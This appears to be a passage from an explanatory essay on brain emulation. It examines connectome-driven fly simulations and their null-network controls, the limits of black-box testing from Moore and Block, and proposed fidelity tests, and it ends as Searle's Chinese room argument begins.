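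When a neuron fires, the model adds w to a synaptic signal in the receiving neuron. This signal fades in about 5 milliseconds, but the voltage takes about 20 milliseconds to respond, so one spike raises the voltage by at most about 16% of w. A connection would need about 160 excitatory synapses for a single spike to raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 7 millivolts needed to reach threshold. Most connections have far fewer, so a neuron normally fires only when many inputs arrive close together.

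The model is silent until someone stimulates it. When the researchers stimulated the taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. To check that this depended on the wiring, they also ran a null network, a scrambled version of the wiring diagram that serves as a control. With the real connection strengths, MN9 fired in every run. With shuffled strengths, it fired in 1 run out of 100. (Fly modellers had used such controls before. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* compared a network of 20,089 neurons with a shuffled one.)

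The model also predicted a previously unknown effect of a little-understood class of taste neurons, labelled by the receptor Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, they inhibited MN9, but not enough to silence it when the sugar signal was strong. When the researchers then used light to activate these neurons in living flies, the flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar solution but still responded to strong solution.

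Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were consistent with their experiments. Each prediction was about particular neurons, such as whether activating a cell type makes the proboscis extend, so the figure does not mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity.

Most of the predictions come from a single screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 of them would extend the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. That makes 101 correct predictions, or 95%, but guessing that no cell type would extend the proboscis would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. Excluding the screen, the model's accuracy falls to 84%, which is impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Human Progress and Futurism later reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy.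 That matches the score on the screen, but the screen tested only whether one part of the proboscis moves.

The model's errors also help show what it lacks. A cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, apparently by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are all silent at rest, so inhibiting them changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in flies but not in the model. When researchers disabled, only in Usnea cells, a gene needed to process neuropeptides (a class of chemical messenger), the effect was the same as silencing the cells. Usnea therefore probably relies on chemical signals that the model leaves out.

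### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks through sand, grooms itself and eats a piece of banana while dots representing its brain flicker alongside. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

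Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the fly combines existing parts. The brain consists of the model by Shiu, who was on the Eon team, and the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly with 87 joints. When a leg touches sugar or virtual dust collects on the antennae, the software activates the corresponding sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, another sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming. MN9 triggers feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

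The brain model sends something like "forward" or "left" to controllers that their makers trained to walk by imitating real flies. The controllers then work out how to move the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this work, and Eon's model includes none of them.

Preserving Hope argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar and otherwise walk forward. Eon Systems itself describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative", since it barely influences what the fly does, and says that its team chose the links between brain and body by hand. The company also warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

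Andregg told The Verge that there are different levels of upload. Preserving Hope replies that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon did anything with it. The critics are right about this, since Eon's fly doesn't meet the roadmap's criteria for a species-generic emulation. It has a handful of behaviours and almost no capacity to learn. It doesn't clearly meet the criteria for a functional brain emulation either, because the brain model has no activity without input.

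Eon could have tested the script objection by replacing the connectome with a null network and checking whether the fly still found the banana, but the company's account doesn't mention such a test.

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after researchers released MaleCNS, a connectome of a male fly that includes the nerve cord. People posted videos of simulated fly brains playing Beat Saber, running Doom and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most do not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demo said it worked on only one track. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome. Such a program may work regardless of the wiring, since researchers have used a worm's connectome to make a fly's body walk.

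### A brain and nerve cord without tuning

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, a preprint from October, trained nothing. They used BANC, a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, and ran its 172,433 neurons with Shiu's equations and values. (About 6,400 of these "neurons" are glia and other cells, but they have almost no output.)

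They first tested the network without a body, on 15 pathways whose role in the animal biologists already know. A pathway had to activate its target, fail to do so in a null network, and meet a criterion for the animal's behaviour that the researchers had written down in advance. In the null network, each neuron kept its number of connections, and each outgoing connection kept its strength and sign, but the targets were random. For example, a neuron that excited one cell through 10 synapses and another through 3 would still have connections of 10 and 3, but to randomly chosen cells.

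Seven pathways passed, four met only some of the conditions or needed a change to the model, and four failed. Those that passed included the response to sugar, the suppression of that response by bitter tastes, and the activation of the giant fibre by cells that detect approaching objects. The giant fibre is a neuron that triggers an escape jump. Pathways generally worked if they supplied about 2% or more of their target's input synapses.

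The failures often had an identifiable cause. For example, the simulated giant fibre did not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because it makes only 13 chemical synapses onto that neuron, counting both sides of the body. In a real fly, the two neurons are also connected by gap junctions, which the connectome doesn't record. When the researchers added a strong enough connection by hand, the motor neuron responded.

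Even some of the passes are weaker evidence than they appear. DNa02 met its criterion because stimulating it on one side increased the signals to the legs on that side. But stronger signals on one side turn the simulated body away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards the side where DNa02 is stimulated. In flies, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side, but the simulated network is silent without stimulation, so it has no activity for DNa02 to reduce.

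The model departed most seriously from biology in its handling of smell. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours. In the model, it activated 68%, and different odours activated nearly the same cells. Once started, the activity continued without any odour. Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to a class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, where smell signals first enter the brain. In flies, much of this excitation passes through gap junctions, but the model treats all the chemical synapses of these neurons as full-strength excitation. When the researchers reduced these synapses to 15% of their original strength, the share of active Kenyon cells fell to about 6%.

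They had to know how many Kenyon cells should respond before they could choose that reduction. This number can be measured by recording from the cells, without knowing what their activity is for, but the connectome did not supply it.

### How the simulated fly found odours

Minnick and colleagues then put the network into the NeuroMechFly body and released it in nine arenas with a total of 32 odour sources, many of them behind walls. Twenty simulated flies with the real wiring reached an average of 30.25 sources, or 95%. Flies with the rewired network reached 5.8, or 18%, and a random walk reached 2.2. When the researchers replayed a fly's recorded leg commands from a slightly rotated start, without letting its senses affect them, the fly found 2% of the sources.

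These flies had the uncorrected odour code, so they navigated successfully with a brain that could hardly tell one odour from another. This was possible because the researchers connected the network to the legs through a hand-written rule, which compares the odour on the left and right sides of the head and calculates which way to turn. The network supplies only one number, the valence, which determines how strongly the fly turns. The software calculates the valence by counting the spikes of mushroom-body output neurons that promote approach, subtracting the spikes of those that promote avoidance, and dividing by a constant.

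If the valence is positive, the rule multiplies the stride of the legs on the side with more odour by:

1 − 0.8 × e × v

Here v is the valence and e is the strength of the difference between the two sides, from 0 to 1. When e is 0.5, the intact network's valence of about 1.41 shortens the strides of the legs on the odour side to 44% of their normal length, so the fly turns sharply towards the odour. The rewired network's valence of about 0.11 shortens them only to 96%, so the fly walks almost straight. A negative valence shortens the strides on the other side instead and turns the fly away.

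The same arrangement produced learning. The researchers simulated a punishment signal that weakens certain synapses onto the output neurons while the fly is near an odour. Afterwards the valence was −0.33, and none of 20 flies reached the source. But with the uncorrected odour code, punishment without any odour worked just as well, because the Kenyon cells were firing constantly. Learning required the odour and the punishment together only after the researchers scaled down the excitatory synapses. The result also depended on how they calculated the valence. When they added up the spikes of all the output neurons, at least 19 of the 20 trained flies still walked to the odour.

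### What two connectomes did in a body

In the November preprint *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran BANC and MaleCNS in simulated bodies for walking and flight. He labelled every engineered part that did something the wiring could not, and made each one switchable. He also used several null networks, each scrambling different information. The table shows how some of them affected MN9's response to sugar.

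| Null network | What it keeps | What it scrambles | MN9's response to sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | The source and strength of each connection | Targets across the whole nervous system | None |
| R1 | Also the broad class of the target | Targets within a class, such as nerve-cord neurons on the left | None |
| R2 | Also the cell type of the target | Targets within a cell type | As strong as with the real wiring, or stronger |
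| W | Who connects to whom | Synapse counts among each neuron's connections | Almost none |

Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but not on which members of a type connect. This result supports the idea that wiring matters, but it provides little evidence about copying an individual, since a fly with different connections within each type would respond to sugar the same way.

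Muñoz Arias usually ran only five null networks of each kind and counted a result as dependent on wiring if the real network's value fell outside their range. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would still have the highest or lowest value of the six a third of the time. He therefore treats a single result as an indication and relies on results that agree across several tests or across both connectomes.

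Both networks, MaleCNS and BANC, extended the proboscis to sugar without engineered help. Both also resisted a push on a leg joint, although one half of this reflex was missing in BANC. The reflex survived when motors and other devices replaced the simulated muscles, in all 20 settings tested for MaleCNS and 19 of 20 for BANC. The descending neurons could control how hard the wings beat and which way the fly turned in flight. In MaleCNS, an approaching object strongly activated the escape neurons on the correct side.

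The spiking model of the leg circuits almost never produced a rhythm, so Muñoz Arias switched to equations for each neuron's average firing rate, with a smooth command signal. The circuits for most of the legs then oscillated, but the six legs never coordinated. The fly couldn't hold itself up and tipped over when placed on its feet. In the air, it tilted past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. It walked only after he added the controller that comes with NeuroMechFly, and flew only after he added one that other researchers had trained. The connectome could steer these controllers but couldn't replace them.

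Muñoz Arias offers three possible reasons for the failures. Synapse counts may be a poor guide to the strength of connections. The models leave out neuromodulators, learning and most gap junctions. The simulated body may also be wrong, since it damps rotation in flight much faster than a real fly's body does. All three concern how accurately the simulation copies the fly, so the failures are evidence against a model made of wiring and identical neurons (a very simple form of the roadmap's level 4), but not against the claim that the right dynamics would produce the right behaviour.

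### Whether the wiring navigates

Muñoz Arias also rebuilt the odour experiment from the description in the October preprint. His version with the real wiring found 22.8 of the 32 sources, compared with 30.25 in the original, a difference outside the margin he had set for a faithful copy. As in the original, the altered networks did much worse. The shuffled network found 6.2 sources, and a network without the main cells of the mushroom body found 2.7.

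He then switched off the hand-written odour rule. The fly with the real wiring found 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk, although its network was still producing a strong valence. When he turned the rule back on and fixed the valence at 1, the wiring made almost no difference:

| Network | Sources found with the network's own valence | Sources found with the valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
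| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

Muñoz Arias concludes that the navigation came from the rule, whereas Minnick and colleagues had written that it "comes from the measured wiring". Their experimental results mostly agree, however. In a test already reported in the October preprint, flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources in a smaller arena when the valence was fixed, and rewired flies reached most of them. The preprint acknowledges in its discussion that this does not show that the connectome computes the turn. It says the wiring supplies the valence, which has to travel through four layers of measured connections.

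That narrower claim is sound for BANC, but it is weaker than it appears. The randomly rewired network's output neurons produced only 7.5 spikes per step, compared with 154 in the real one, so very little activity was reaching them. And 75 of the 104 output neurons count as promoting approach, so almost any widespread activity will give a positive valence. The difference between 95% and 18% may therefore show only that the rewired network carries far less activity to the mushroom body's output. The MaleCNS results support this reading. Muñoz Arias adjusted the constant in the valence formula separately for each network there, so the rewired one kept a valence of 1.27, and it found more sources than the real one (23.6 against 19.7).

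His rebuild missed its own standard of accuracy, so it can't show why the original fly scored so highly. But the finding that matters is that the fly navigates whenever the valence is high, which both preprints report. Muñoz Arias found a similar problem in his own work. His walking fly, which had no odour rule and steered only through descending neurons, found 5 sources with BANC. That was better than chance, but replaying its movements without sensory input did about as well.

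### Where knowledge of function entered

Apart from Blue Brain, all of these models used some functional knowledge, but in different places.

| Model | Knowledge used to build the network | Knowledge used to give it inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain | None about what the circuit computes | None for a task, since it performed none |
| Spaun | What each group of neurons should represent and compute | Which tasks to perform, and how to control the arm |
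| Shiu's model | That sugar should activate MN9, which the team used to set the strength of a synapse | Which neurons detect each taste, and what MN9 does |
| Eon's fly | The same, and the motion-detection task that trained the visual model | What a few descending neurons do, and controllers that already walk and groom |
| Minnick's fly | Shiu's value for a synapse and, in some tests, how many Kenyon cells should respond | Which output neurons promote approach, and a rule for turning towards odours |
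| Muñoz Arias' flies | That the response to sugar should be selective, and corrections to signs and one smell pathway | A detector for take-off, and controllers for walking and flight |

In the fly models, very little of this knowledge is about how the brain works inside. Shiu and colleagues did not specify how a fly decides to eat, and their network of 127,400 neurons still carried the signal from taste to movement. This is the best support so far for the claim that a copied circuit can do its job without an explanation. (The response to sugar is weaker evidence than the Ir94e result, because the researchers had used it to set the model's one free number.)

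Connecting the network to a body requires much more knowledge. Someone had to know that a particular neuron signals a left turn before a controller could produce the turn. A more complete emulation might avoid this, because its motor neurons would drive simulated muscles directly and nobody would have to interpret their signals. When Muñoz Arias tried this with the legs, the simulated flies fell over.

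This also limits what a null network can show. If a model's designer chose one number to connect the brain to the body, scrambling the wiring tests only whether the network produces that number, not whether the brain would have controlled the body without the designer's help.

The builders can make progress without a theory of walking. Minnick and colleagues suggest adding the missing features, such as gap junctions, background activity and different strengths for different transmitters, one at a time and repeating the same tests after each change. If one of these additions got the simulated fly to stand and walk without a controller, the builders would know what the copy had lacked, though they might still not know how the nerve cord coordinates six legs.

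## What a match in activity or behaviour shows about the mechanism

If a simulated fly stood up and walked without a controller, its builders would still have to find out whether they had copied the fly's nervous system or found another way to make it walk. They could compare its movements or its neural activity with a real fly's. But even a very good copy would not match the original spike for spike, so they would first have to decide how close a match to expect.

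### Why a good copy drifts away from the original

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a model starts with an error of one millionth of the full range of its activity, and the error keeps doubling. After 20 doublings, the error has grown about a millionfold and is as large as the range itself, so the model no longer predicts exactly what the brain is doing. If errors doubled every 10 milliseconds (a figure chosen for the example), this would take a fifth of a second. Better measurements would help very little, since an initial error a thousand times smaller would add only 10 doublings, or another tenth of a second.

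Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics, because even a system of three neurons can be chaotic. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) measured how much a small disturbance grows in living rats' barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Inhibitory neurons stop the firing from growing out of control, but the cortex's activity soon differs from what it would have been without the extra spike.

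London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in the first worked example had to rise 20 millivolts from rest to fire. London and colleagues describe the fluctuations as pure noise, which carries no information, and conclude that the cortex probably relies on how often neurons fire rather than exactly when. It could also use large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise, but these were very rare in their recordings. If the cortex does rely on firing rates, an emulator's task would be easier, because rates are less sensitive to small errors than the timing of each spike.

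More recent work suggests that the effects of a disturbance aren't all noise. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other neurons they recorded fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. A computer could identify which of up to ten cells the light had stimulated from the activity of those other neurons, with accuracy far above chance. The computer had been trained on many labelled trials, which a mouse doesn't have, so this doesn't prove that the brain uses the information. But a modeller who replaced all such variation with random numbers might lose some of that information.

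The amount of noise also depends on where researchers look and how carefully they track the animal. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from layer 4 of the barrel cortex while mice touched things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch began. The number of spikes often varied as little as is mathematically possible. Some variation is unavoidable when the average isn't a whole number, because a neuron can only fire whole spikes. A model that matched only the average firing rates would be a poor copy of these cells.

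Because of chaos and noise, an emulation has to reproduce the range of things the brain might have done, with the right probabilities, rather than the exact path it took. Suppose researchers touch a whisker 100 times in the same way, and a neuron fires once on 70 trials and twice on the other 30. A faithful model would show the same 70–30 split, but not on the same trials, so its response would differ from the neuron's on about 42 trials. Repeating the experiment on the same neuron would produce just as many mismatches. A model that always fired once would differ on only 30 trials, so a score based on trial-by-trial accuracy would rank it above the faithful model.

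The range must also cover how neurons vary together, since two neurons that each fire half the time might always fire together or always take turns. Some differences, though, may not matter. The model network in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* has many more neurons than stimulus features to represent, so individual spikes vary a great deal while the overall representation stays stable. A tester who compared only spikes would count that variation as error. Comparing the representations requires knowing what the neurons represent, which is part of a functional account.

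### What experiments on a black box can't settle

Showing that a model works the way the brain does is harder than showing that it has had the right range of outputs in every test so far, and some of the difficulty remains even without noise. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what someone could learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input moves the machine to its next state in a fixed way. He described their behaviour as "strictly deterministic", in a passage that Phillips quotes in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*.

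Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine unless the experimenter knows a limit on how many states it has. For example, a box might have a button that turns a lamp on or off with each press. If the button works 1,000 times in a row, the box may contain a two-state switch, or it may contain a counter that makes the lamp stick at press 1,001. More presses can only rule out counters that would have run out by then.

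The counter needs at least 1,001 states, because it must be in a different state after each press to keep count. If the experimenter knew that the box had no more than 10 states, a few presses would be enough to rule out the counter. Moore showed that a finite experiment can identify a machine if the number of its states has a known limit and the machine can get from any state to any other. But even then, the experiment identifies only how the machine will behave, so two boxes with different parts inside count as the same machine if they would respond identically to every possible series of presses.

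Another of Moore's theorems is about finding out what state a machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this theorem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp that lights only when the box is in state 4.

| Starting state | After the left button | After the right button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The left button distinguishes state 1 from state 2, because the lamp lights up if the box was in state 1 but not if it was in state 2. The right button distinguishes 1 from 3 in the same way. But the left button sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, and no further presses can reveal which of them the box was in. The right button likewise makes 1 and 2 impossible to tell apart. An experimenter with only one box can't find out which of the three unlit states it started in, even though a test exists for every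 pair.

Testing a brain also changes it. Asking someone to recall a holiday, for example, may alter the memory. An emulation can be reset to the same saved state before each test, but the original brain can't. This is one reason to scan a brain's structure instead of trying to infer it all from behaviour. Moore's limits apply only to someone who can't examine a system's internals.

A real brain presumably has a finite number of distinguishable states, but too many for Moore's more encouraging result to help. Even a very simple set of inputs is too large to test in full. If a tester either gives or withholds a pulse every 10 milliseconds for one second, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁰. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 40 million billion years. Testers therefore have to choose a tiny sample carefully. Someone who suspected that the lamp box contained a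 counter would keep pressing the button, and someone who suspected a loose wire would shake the box.

### Block's lookup machine

Even if someone had time to test every input, the results might not reveal the mechanism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers has listed every possible conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To make those remarks convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth.

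The machine would have a sensible answer to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who might play brilliantly without understanding chess.

Block extends the argument from conversation to all behaviour. Sense organs could round off their signals very finely without changing what a person does, so a person could have only finitely many series of sensations in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each, and a robot with that list would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

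He claims only that some internal processes rule out intelligence, whatever behaviour they produce. This leaves room for intelligent beings that don't think like humans. If Martians turned out to have a very different psychology, he says, it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent. He admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks, but he suspects it has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving.

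The machine passes the roadmap's personalised test for level 6a, at least in an hour of typed conversation, but it isn't an emulation of Aunt Bertha. Its internal state is just a record of the conversation so far, and its update function adds one more sentence. Block's argument therefore supports defining emulation by internal dynamics, as the roadmap does. It also suggests that matching behaviour alone isn't enough for cognition, let alone experience.

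Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could choose from 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would need answers for 10⁹⁰ different conversations, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't damage Block's argument, because a merely possible machine is enough to refute the definition of intelligence he is attacking. But it matters to anyone testing a real emulation. A program that fits on a real computer and copes with thousands of unexpected questions can't be looking up all the answers, so it must have some general way of producing them, though the test doesn't show whether that way resembles the brain's.

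### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) produced the right behaviour with the wrong mechanism by connecting a simulation of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly. They had started the project a few months before Eon's video came out and hurried to finish it afterwards, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

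The connections between the worm's 302 neurons were fixed, and their strengths depended on the number of synapses. The fly had 148 sensors for the position and movement of its legs and body. The researchers fed random mixtures of these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. An artificial neural network called a decoder then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. Only the decoder was trained, with rewards for reproducing the joint movements of real walking flies.

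The model walked very realistically, with well-coordinated legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity" and that their model reveals nothing about either animal.

They think the worm's connectome serves only as a source of varied signals for the decoder to combine, a technique called reservoir computing. In a simple case, each leg needs a command that rises and falls once per step, with different timing for different legs. If the activity of two neurons also rises and falls once per step, but one lags a quarter of a cycle behind the other, a decoder can add the two signals in different proportions to get a rhythm with any timing. The activity of the worm's neurons did rise and fall with each step, because the moving legs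 were driving the neurons through the sensors. The neurons may have done little more than pass the legs' rhythm on to the decoder.

Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected network would do just as well, but they didn't try one. In the reviews published with *The digital sphinx*, one reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or a simpler system. Another reviewer pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might be better than a random network at producing a walking rhythm. Without the control, the experiment shows that a worm's connectome can make a fly walk, but not that any network can. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that others in the field should use the same control.

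A third reviewer doubted that the model was as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues said, and suspected that a worm's connectome would be worse at controlling behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was wrong, because they had put a worm's connectome in a fly's body. The reviewer asked whether, if they had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses properly, they could have told from the trained model itself whether it meant anything.

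One suggestion in the reviews is that a meaningful solution might use only a few of the available neurons, whereas the sphinx uses many. This distinction doesn't seem reliable, because real brains also spread information widely. Most of the network that Ribeiro and colleagues observed in mice carried information about which neuron the light had stimulated.

A better approach would be to compare the model with facts that played no part in its training. For example, researchers could silence a neuron in the model that makes real flies turn left, and see whether the simulated fly can no longer turn left. The simulated fly would have to lose the same ability as the real fly and keep the others. Stumbling wouldn't be enough, because silencing almost any neuron might disrupt a decoder trained with all of them active. The test would also need experiments on real flies for comparison, so the trained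 model alone isn't enough.

### Predicting a brain without copying it

A model can also predict a brain's activity, not just an animal's behaviour, without working like a brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching videos. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to new videos, and to moving dots and other patterns unlike the training videos. After a little extra training, it did the same for new mice.

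Each recorded neuron corresponds to an output of the network, and these outputs don't send signals to one another, so the network doesn't model the cortex's wiring. Switching off one output would have no effect on the rest, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues found that disturbing a single real neuron affected many others. Even so, the values the network learned for each neuron helped predict its anatomical type and some of its connections. A model can evidently contain information about a mechanism without reproducing it, which makes such models useful for filling in what a scan leaves out.

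Binz and colleagues did something similar for human choices in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They built a model called Centaur by further training a large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in altered versions of the experiments, such as those with a new story or an extra option.

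Critics soon found that Centaur doesn't share the limits of the people it predicts. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat back about seven digits, and it repeated 256. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to choose option A, but Centaur often gave the original task's correct answer instead. At least in these tasks, it seems to have learned patterns in the questions and answers rather than how to follow instructions as a person would.

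These failures are informative because the tests moved away from the data Centaur had learned from. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, make the same point about weather forecasting. A statistical forecast based on previous days and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere might usually give similar predictions. Linssen and Koene expect the simulation to do better in situations that nobody adjusted it for, because its parts correspond to the causes of the weather. If they are right, the most useful tests of an emulation are those furthest from the data its builders used.

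### Which tests count for most

The table ranks five tests from weakest to strongest, using the roadmap's levels of success. Each result is for a model that has also passed the tests above it.

| Test | What passing it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the data used to build the model | No level on its own | Whether the model works in any other situation |
| Predicting responses to new stimuli | Part of level 3, and part of level 4 if the tests cover many kinds of behaviour | Whether the internal causes are the same |
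| Responding correctly to lesions and stimulation | Level 3, with the right causes for the parts tested | Slow processes, and disturbances nobody tried |
| Learning and changing over time | Level 4 | Whether the model copies one individual |
| Showing an individual's traits and memories | Level 5, and level 6a if it can fill the person's role | Whether it has experiences, and whether it is the same person |

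Fitting known data is the weakest test of a model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. New stimuli are a better test, and the more they differ from the training data, the better the test. For a network trained on videos, moving dots are a harder test than another video, but both are still visual stimuli shown to a mouse.

Lesions and stimulation are more revealing because they test what causes what. For example, a modern computer can run Donkey Kong on the Visual6502 simulator, which reproduces the original chip's transistors, or on an ordinary game emulator, which reproduces only its instructions. The pictures on the screen don't show which one is running, but an experimenter can disable a particular transistor only in the Visual6502 simulator, because the game emulator doesn't model transistors. The difference doesn't matter to someone playing the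 game, but nobody knows which parts of a brain an emulation can safely leave out. A brain model should therefore get the effects of damage right at least down to the smallest parts it includes.

Even this test can cover only a small sample of the possible cases. Someone could silence each neuron in Shiu and colleagues' fly model in turn on a computer, but there are about 8 billion pairs to test, and every result needs a matching experiment on living flies.

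Learning should be tested next because a model might pass all the earlier tests with connections that never change. Linssen and Koene note that the relevant processes in a brain last from less than a millisecond to many years. If a model were fitted to an afternoon's recordings, its inability to form a lasting memory might not show until the next day. To test learning, researchers could train the model and a group of animals on the same task, then compare how fast they learn, what they forget and which mistakes they make. They would need several animals because two mice given identical training would not learn at exactly the same rate.

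Reproducing an individual's traits is the most demanding test, but only for a model that has passed the others, since even Block's machine could imitate Aunt Bertha. To meet the roadmap's standard for level 5, an emulation's activity must be more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's. Researchers could test this in animals. Suppose they recorded brain activity in 20 mice, then scanned five of them and built a model of each. Someone who didn't know which model came from which mouse would have at most about a 1 in 1.9 million chance of matching all five correctly by luck. A model built from averages would fail, even if it predicted a typical mouse's activity well.

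This test could also reveal errors that the others would miss. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers who mapped the brain of a fly larva probably overlooked some of its synapses. If synapses store memories, similar omissions in a human brain scan could leave the emulation with missing or distorted memories. The emulation might still talk and learn normally, so testers would notice these errors only if they knew what the person used to remember. They would have to collect that information before a destructive scan.

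Linssen and Koene want a framework of legal and ethical standards that includes a minimum set of standardised tests. The tests would measure both the simulated network's activity and the emulated person's performance on a wide range of skills. A model's "fidelity" would be how well its behaviour matches that of the original individual, or that of typical brains. They acknowledge that combining the results into one score is hard. People would disagree, for example, about whether an emulation that preserved a pianist's skill but lost some childhood memories was more faithful than one that did the reverse.

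Koene's organisation, the Carboncopies Foundation, puts more weight on what happens inside the brain. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that an emulation should score higher if its neurons fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's, rather than if it reaches food faster. It suggests checking whether a simulated fly has the same internal compass as a real one, and whether it carries the memories of a particular fly. It also recommends examining the network when the fly isn't doing a task.

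This is a better standard than success at a task, but it can't require an emulation to match every spike. Chaos would make even a perfect copy diverge from the original, and healthy lobsters produce the same rhythm with different internal values. The original brain's own variation is a reasonable basis for setting a tolerance. If a person's test results, recordings and recollections change by a certain amount from one week to the next, no one could reasonably ask an emulation to differ from that person by less. Researchers can measure this variation for each test without a theory of how the brain works.

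## Whether running the dynamics produces a mind or only models one

Even if an emulation passed all of these tests, including those comparing its memories with the original person's, a sceptic could still say that it only modelled a mind, as a weather program models a storm. The sceptic could say this even if the emulation talked about its childhood and complained of headaches. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this view, and he applied it to accurate copies of a brain as well as to ordinary software.

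### The Chinese room and the water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues against "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching some characters with others by their shapes. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers as good as a native speaker's. He has everything a computer running the same program would have, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

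Searle considers a reply, which he attributes to Berkeley and MIT, that amounts to brain emulation. Its proponents imagine a program that simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. They argue that if we deny that this machine understands the story, we would also have to deny that the speaker does.

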